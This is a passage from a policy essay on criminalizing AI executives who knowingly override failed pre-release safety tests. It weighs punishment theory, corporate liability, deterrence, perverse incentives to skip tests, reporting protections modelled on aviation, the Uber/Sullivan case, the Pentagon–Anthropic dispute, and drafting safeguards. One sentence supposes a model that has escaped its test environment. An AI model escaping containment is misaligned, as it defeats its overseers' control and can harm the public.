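The criminologist Andrew von Hirsch offered another reply. He argued that censure appeals to people's conscience, while hard treatment (the unpleasant part of a punishment) gives them an additional, self-interested reason to obey. On this view, condemnation justifies convicting R, but much of the case for prison depends on whether prison deters. The evidence that long sentences deter better than short ones is weak, so the expressive theory cannot justify a 20-year term by itself.

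### Blaming the company as well

Convicting one executive may excuse everyone else. Feinberg thought it useful that punishment clears other people of suspicion, but R's company could exploit this by calling R a rogue and continuing to reward managers for speed. In *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, Buell (2022) argues that prosecuting individuals cannot place blame on the institution.

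It makes sense to prosecute the company as well as its executives. Buell argues that people care about their employer's reputation because it affects their prospects and their view of themselves, so convicting the company can push employees who were never charged to change how it works. A company also cannot insure its reputation or have someone else reimburse the loss, the way Purdue reimbursed its executives for their payments. According to *Corporations Under Criminal Law*, courts originally made companies criminally liable partly out of fairness to individuals, who would otherwise have carried all the blame.

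Vikramaditya Khanna, a law professor, doubts that customers care whether a case against a company is civil or criminal, and suggests that officials could condemn the company just as well in a widely publicized letter. Buell replies that a letter lacks the authority of a jury's verdict. His reply seems right, but he acknowledges that researchers still need to find out whose opinion a conviction changes, and how.

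Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, who set out their theory in *Battle for our Souls* (2023), consider corporate liability vital if the law is to deter individuals by expressing condemnation. But they add in ProMarket that this works only if governments reliably detect and sanction most offenders. Expressing condemnation therefore does not remove the need to audit AI releases.

Punishing a company also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its indictment in 2002, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. According to a review in Jotwell, Buell, who helped prosecute Andersen, now thinks that companies can deserve retribution but cannot suffer it. He therefore defends corporate convictions only by their effects.

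In 2006, he proposed convicting a company only if its employee acted primarily to benefit it. R's release earned shareholders $2 billion and R only $6 million, but a jury might find that R acted primarily for the $6 million. The company would then avoid conviction even if it had designed the stock awards that tempted R.

### Where blame and deterrence disagree

The penalty that would deter R is often very different from the one R deserves. The table starts from a 10% chance of conviction and changes one fact at a time. At that 10% chance, three years in prison would outweigh R's gain.

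| What changes | Penalty needed for deterrence | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of conviction falls to 1% | Rises to 30 years | The same |
| A founder gains $200 million from the same decision | Rises about 33 times in dollars | About the same |
| R sincerely wants to keep a careless rival from getting ahead, and values this at $50 million | Rises to 28 years | Lower |
| R did not know about the failed test | A conviction might still make other managers check | Much lower |

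Prosecutors' poor record of finding overrides does not make any one override more wrong. If a judge gave R 30 years because of that record, R would be serving most of the sentence for the failures of the enforcement system. The case is even harder if R is sincere, because the strength of R's belief makes R both less blameworthy and harder to deter.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated why a society should punish at all from whom it should punish and how much. Lawmakers could similarly create the offense to deter overrides, but limit it to people who acted knowingly and cap the sentence at what a knowing override deserves. Suppose the cap is five years, which R would find as bad as losing $100 million, and a court also takes the $6 million gain. The threat would deter R if the chance of conviction were above about 5.7%. If the chance were lower, the state should hire more auditors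 instead of lengthening the sentence.

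## Could the threat of prosecution make AI development less safe?

It could, if the offense is badly drafted. Executives who can go to prison for overriding a failed test have a reason to avoid running the test at all. Companies also have a reason to promise less publicly if their executives can go to prison for breaking those promises. A narrow offense removes much of this danger, but it does less to restrain a government that wants to punish a company it dislikes, and it does almost nothing about developers in countries without such a law.

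### Tests that nobody runs

If the offense requires knowledge, an executive is safest from prosecution when they know nothing about a model's dangers. They could cut the testing budget, ask for results by phone rather than in writing, or tell staff to run only the required tests. Fewer people would then know about the dangers, but the model would be no safer.

The law can protect compulsory tests fairly easily. Releasing the model without running one is also an override, and prosecutors can prove it from R's approval and the missing result. Deliberately avoiding a bad result would also count as knowledge. Optional tests are harder to protect. A lawyer worried about prosecution would cancel them first, yet developers learn about new dangers partly because staff try things that no rule requires.

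China offers good evidence that penalties can distort safety reporting. In 2004, the central government began giving each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and officials in a province that exceeded one could miss promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the ceilings with reported deaths in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In every category, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Accidents alone would not produce such a sharp drop at an official target, so some officials probably manipulated the count.

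Reported deaths also fell more in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives. Some of that fall may well have been real, but reported deaths alone cannot show how much. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors should imagine being an inspector and ask how they would respond "in terms of manipulating their performance measures" as well as by improving safety.

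R has less reason to cheat than those officials did, because R can avoid prosecution by delaying the release, whereas they could lose a promotion over accidents they only partly controlled. But the same weakness remains, because R's own staff produce the score that decides whether R may release the model. An auditor could look for the Chinese pattern, which here would mean many models narrowly passing and hardly any narrowly failing. Since each company releases only a few frontier models, that pattern might take years to appear, and an auditor would find out sooner by rerunning some of the tests.

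### Protecting people who report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tries to discourage concealment by waiving some penalties. Since 1975, it has encouraged pilots, mechanics and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which removes names before sharing the findings. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or license suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports, and the FAA says NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

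The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name.

An AI version of this program would protect an engineer who set up a test incorrectly, or an on-call employee who wrongly let an evaluation continue. These people often know the most about what went wrong. It would not protect R, who released the model deliberately. The law should also protect an employee who helps carry out an override under orders and then reports it. Aviation's rule would not protect that employee if they had acted deliberately.

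Ten days is probably too long a reporting deadline for AI, because a model that has escaped its test environment can do a lot in that time. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and individuals could have the same deadline. Prosecutors could still bring a case if they learned of the violation from another source, as the FAA can, so an executive could not make evidence unusable by putting it in a protected report.

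### Shorter safety frameworks

Suppose one company's framework requires a model to pass 20 tests and a competitor's requires five. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing each test, the first company has a 33% chance of at least one failure before a release, and the second has a 10% chance. Executives at the more careful company would have to choose between delaying a release and committing a crime more than three times as often. Their lawyers would advise them to require fewer tests, or to replace "must pass" with "we will consider".

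Companies can already separate what they promise from what the law can enforce. OpenAI, for example, wrote a narrower framework for SB 53, though it may have had other reasons for doing so and faced only civil penalties. The threat of prison would give every developer a much stronger reason to do the same.

A legal minimum avoids most of this. The offense would cover only the tests that the law requires of every large developer, which no company could remove. If a company promised 15 more tests, its executives would face no extra criminal risk, though the company could still face civil fines for breaking those promises. R could then override one of the extra tests without fearing prison. That is a real loss, but the company might never have adopted the extra tests if breaching them could lead to prison.

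Regulators might also choose minimum tests that measure the wrong thing, and companies might do nothing beyond them. The list of tests would need regular updates, but executives must know what the criminal law requires before they decide whether to release a model. One solution is to apply a new test only to models released at least 90 days after the regulator publishes it, and to use the emergency order for dangers that cannot wait.

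### Who takes the job

Careful people may refuse a post that carries a risk of prison, leaving it to someone who worries less. In October 2014, while Britain was preparing its criminal offense for reckless senior bankers, Alan Thomson resigned from the board of HSBC's British bank, reportedly because of the new liability. British banks have still kept filling their senior posts. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the Senior Managers Regime had improved individuals' behavior, though firms have an obvious reason to answer their own regulator favorably. Nobody is known to have been charged with the offense, so there is little evidence from Britain of how people react to a conviction.

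The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is an example from cybersecurity. He took the job in April 2015, a month after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into how the company handled data. In 2016, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program that normally rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements that, prosecutors said, falsely stated they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC until a new chief executive learned of the payment in 2017 and fired Sullivan.

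A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

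Sullivan's crime was covering up a breach. A security chief who has weak defenses but reports a breach honestly does not commit that crime, so in principle the conviction should encourage people to report. But it also shows how blame can fall on the person with "security" in their title. Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the government convicted him for "the crime of doing his job". Their account is one-sided, but they point out that 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded. These included an in-house lawyer who managed the FTC proceeding and Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, who approved the payment. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

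An AI offense that covered whoever is "responsible for safety" would risk the same result. The offense should instead cover the person who authorizes the release, and a safety officer who told that person in writing that the model had failed should have a complete defense.

The Sullivan case also left the boundaries of the crime unclear, which frightens careful people more than reckless ones. Appeals courts disagree about whether judges must tell jurors to look for a link between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the government came to agree that the law requires such a link. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction although the jury had received no separate instruction on it.

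In a 2026 survey of security chiefs by the software company Splunk, 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. Security Magazine's *70% of cybersecurity leaders influenced by personal liability concerns* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 500 people in Britain and the United States by the security company BlackFog. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* adds that about a third of them called the trend towards personal liability a no-win situation, in which they face trouble at work if they report failings and prosecution if they don't.

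People who are worried may not leave, and people in these jobs have other reasons to leave. BetaNews' *A quarter of cybersecurity leaders are ready to quit* reports that 24% of respondents in another BlackFog survey were looking for a new position. Of those considering leaving, 93% said stress and job demands were affecting their decision. A recruiter quoted in Korn Ferry's *Cybersecurity* blames burnout and the fear of being fired. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could have a similar effect without any prosecutor being involved.

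Higher pay can offset some of the risk. If the safety manager in the earlier example thought there was a 0.5% chance of a wrongful lifetime ban, which would cost them $12.5 million, the expected loss would be $62,500, or about 6% of a year's pay, and the company could easily cover that. Most people would find it much harder to put a price on a wrongful prison sentence, so the law should make it easy for a careful employee to prove that they objected.

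### A government with a grudge

Officials who want to hurt an AI company could misuse a new criminal offense. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that this worry is realistic.

In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to comply. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might, for example, sabotage military systems. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon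 went ahead with the designation.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and violated the statute at issue there. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after it had already taken two of the three measures the memo was supposed to justify. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery.

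On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way under the other statute, finding "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority did not require the government to show malice, because it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also found "no causal connection" between the label and Anthropic's public statements, because Hegseth was responding to failed contract talks. Judge Henderson, who dissented, called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

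On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) gives the court's record since 2018 as the main reason to expect it to agree to a rehearing.

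The courts disagree about the government's motive, but even on the account more favorable to the Pentagon, the dispute that led to the label was over restrictions Anthropic considered necessary for safety. If breaking safety commitments were a crime, a company that kept its commitments would not be guilty. But officials could still threaten to investigate all its past releases unless it dropped a restriction they disliked.

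A criminal case would be much harder for the government to win than the dispute over the label. Judges may defer to officials on national security, but a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that R had knowingly broken a rule. Prosecutors normally also need a grand jury's approval to charge a federal felony, and grand juries sometimes refuse. In December 2025, two grand juries in Virginia declined to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general and a prominent opponent of Trump, after a judge had dismissed an earlier indictment. But subpoenas, legal bills and nervous customers can damage a company long before a grand jury votes. A defendant who claims that prosecutors chose them for political reasons must usually show that the government did not prosecute others who did the same thing, which is difficult in an industry with so few companies.

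A government could also protect its friends. Dean Baker, the economist who compared AI executives to drunk drivers in Common Dreams, doubts that Trump's Justice Department would prosecute them in the public interest. He suspects that after a major incident it would bring a case mainly to get a payoff for dropping it, so he looks to state prosecutors instead. A president also cannot pardon state crimes, only federal ones. In March 2025, Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, founder of the truck company Nikola, after a federal jury convicted him of defrauding investors.

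Baker makes a good argument for letting states prosecute, but state attorneys general have political ambitions too, and there are many of them. If each of the 50 states independently had a 1% chance of bringing an unjustified case over a release, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. The law could reduce this risk by reserving each case for the state where the executive made the decision, but that would give California's prosecutors most of the power over the industry.

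### Work that moves abroad

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for an emergency session on AI and warned against smothering American innovation. "We will lose the race to China," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. Johnson was making a prediction about competition and gave no evidence that criminal liability makes companies move.

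The history of bribery law is a useful comparison. In 1977, the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, while companies from other rich countries could generally still do so. In 1995, the economist James Hines found that American business activity in corrupt countries fell after the law passed. But in 2000, the economist Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors did not avoid corrupt countries noticeably more than investors from other rich countries did. Most of those other countries signed a treaty in 1997 requiring them to ban foreign bribery as well.

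A frontier developer could not easily move its data centers, staff and customers to escape the law. The statute could also cover any model offered to Americans, and any American executive who authorizes a release from abroad. It would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that sells elsewhere, even though a serious accident at that company could harm people everywhere.

Suppose the offense stops R's release, preventing $5 billion in expected harm, but the delay helps a foreign rival that may release a model twice as dangerous. If released, the rival's model would cause $10 billion in expected harm. The law still does more good than harm unless it raises the chance of that release by more than 50 percentage points. If the rival's model were ten times as dangerous as R's, the threshold would be 10 points. Delaying one release is unlikely to change a rival's plans that much, but slowing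 every American developer for years might.

### What drafting can fix

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has said that anyone "creating an AI that is doing illegal things" should face liability or criminal sanction. Read literally, that would cover developers who had followed every rule and had no warning of what their model would do. Those developers would have good reason to hide incidents, and careful people would be wise to avoid the job. An offense limited to knowingly overriding a clear legal obligation would give honest employees little to fear and companies no reason to cut back their voluntary commitments.

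An outside body could settle in advance what the obligation requires. R would send the test results to a licensed auditor and ask whether the model may be released. If the auditor approved in writing and R had disclosed everything relevant, R could not be guilty. If R released the model after the auditor refused, R could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule. Such a ruling could have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before OpenAI released it. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed bills to create a pathway for outside audits of the top AI companies and a registry of auditors. The regulator should assign the auditor so that a developer cannot choose the most lenient one.

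Advance rulings would also limit political prosecutions, because a prosecutor could not invent a stricter reading of the rule after the release. Requiring independent approval for each prosecution would add another check. In England, only the financial regulators, a government minister or the director of public prosecutions can start or approve a case under the offense for reckless senior bankers.

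This check would be weaker in the United States. The president controls federal prosecutors, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended protections that had kept presidents from firing agency officials at will. A federal panel whose members the president could dismiss would add little protection. Congress could instead forbid any charge unless an auditor had told the executive to stop, although the government would still license the auditors and might pressure them. A state could require a panel of retired judges to approve charges.

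A statute can also prohibit a particular abuse. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026) describes language in a defense bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A law creating an AI offense could similarly bar investigations based on a company's refusal of a government contract. Officials could still investigate on a pretext, and the company might spend years proving it.

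An American statute cannot make a laboratory in Beijing obey a safety rule. That would take an agreement between governments, which could take many years to reach. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention was signed in 1997, 20 years after the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.
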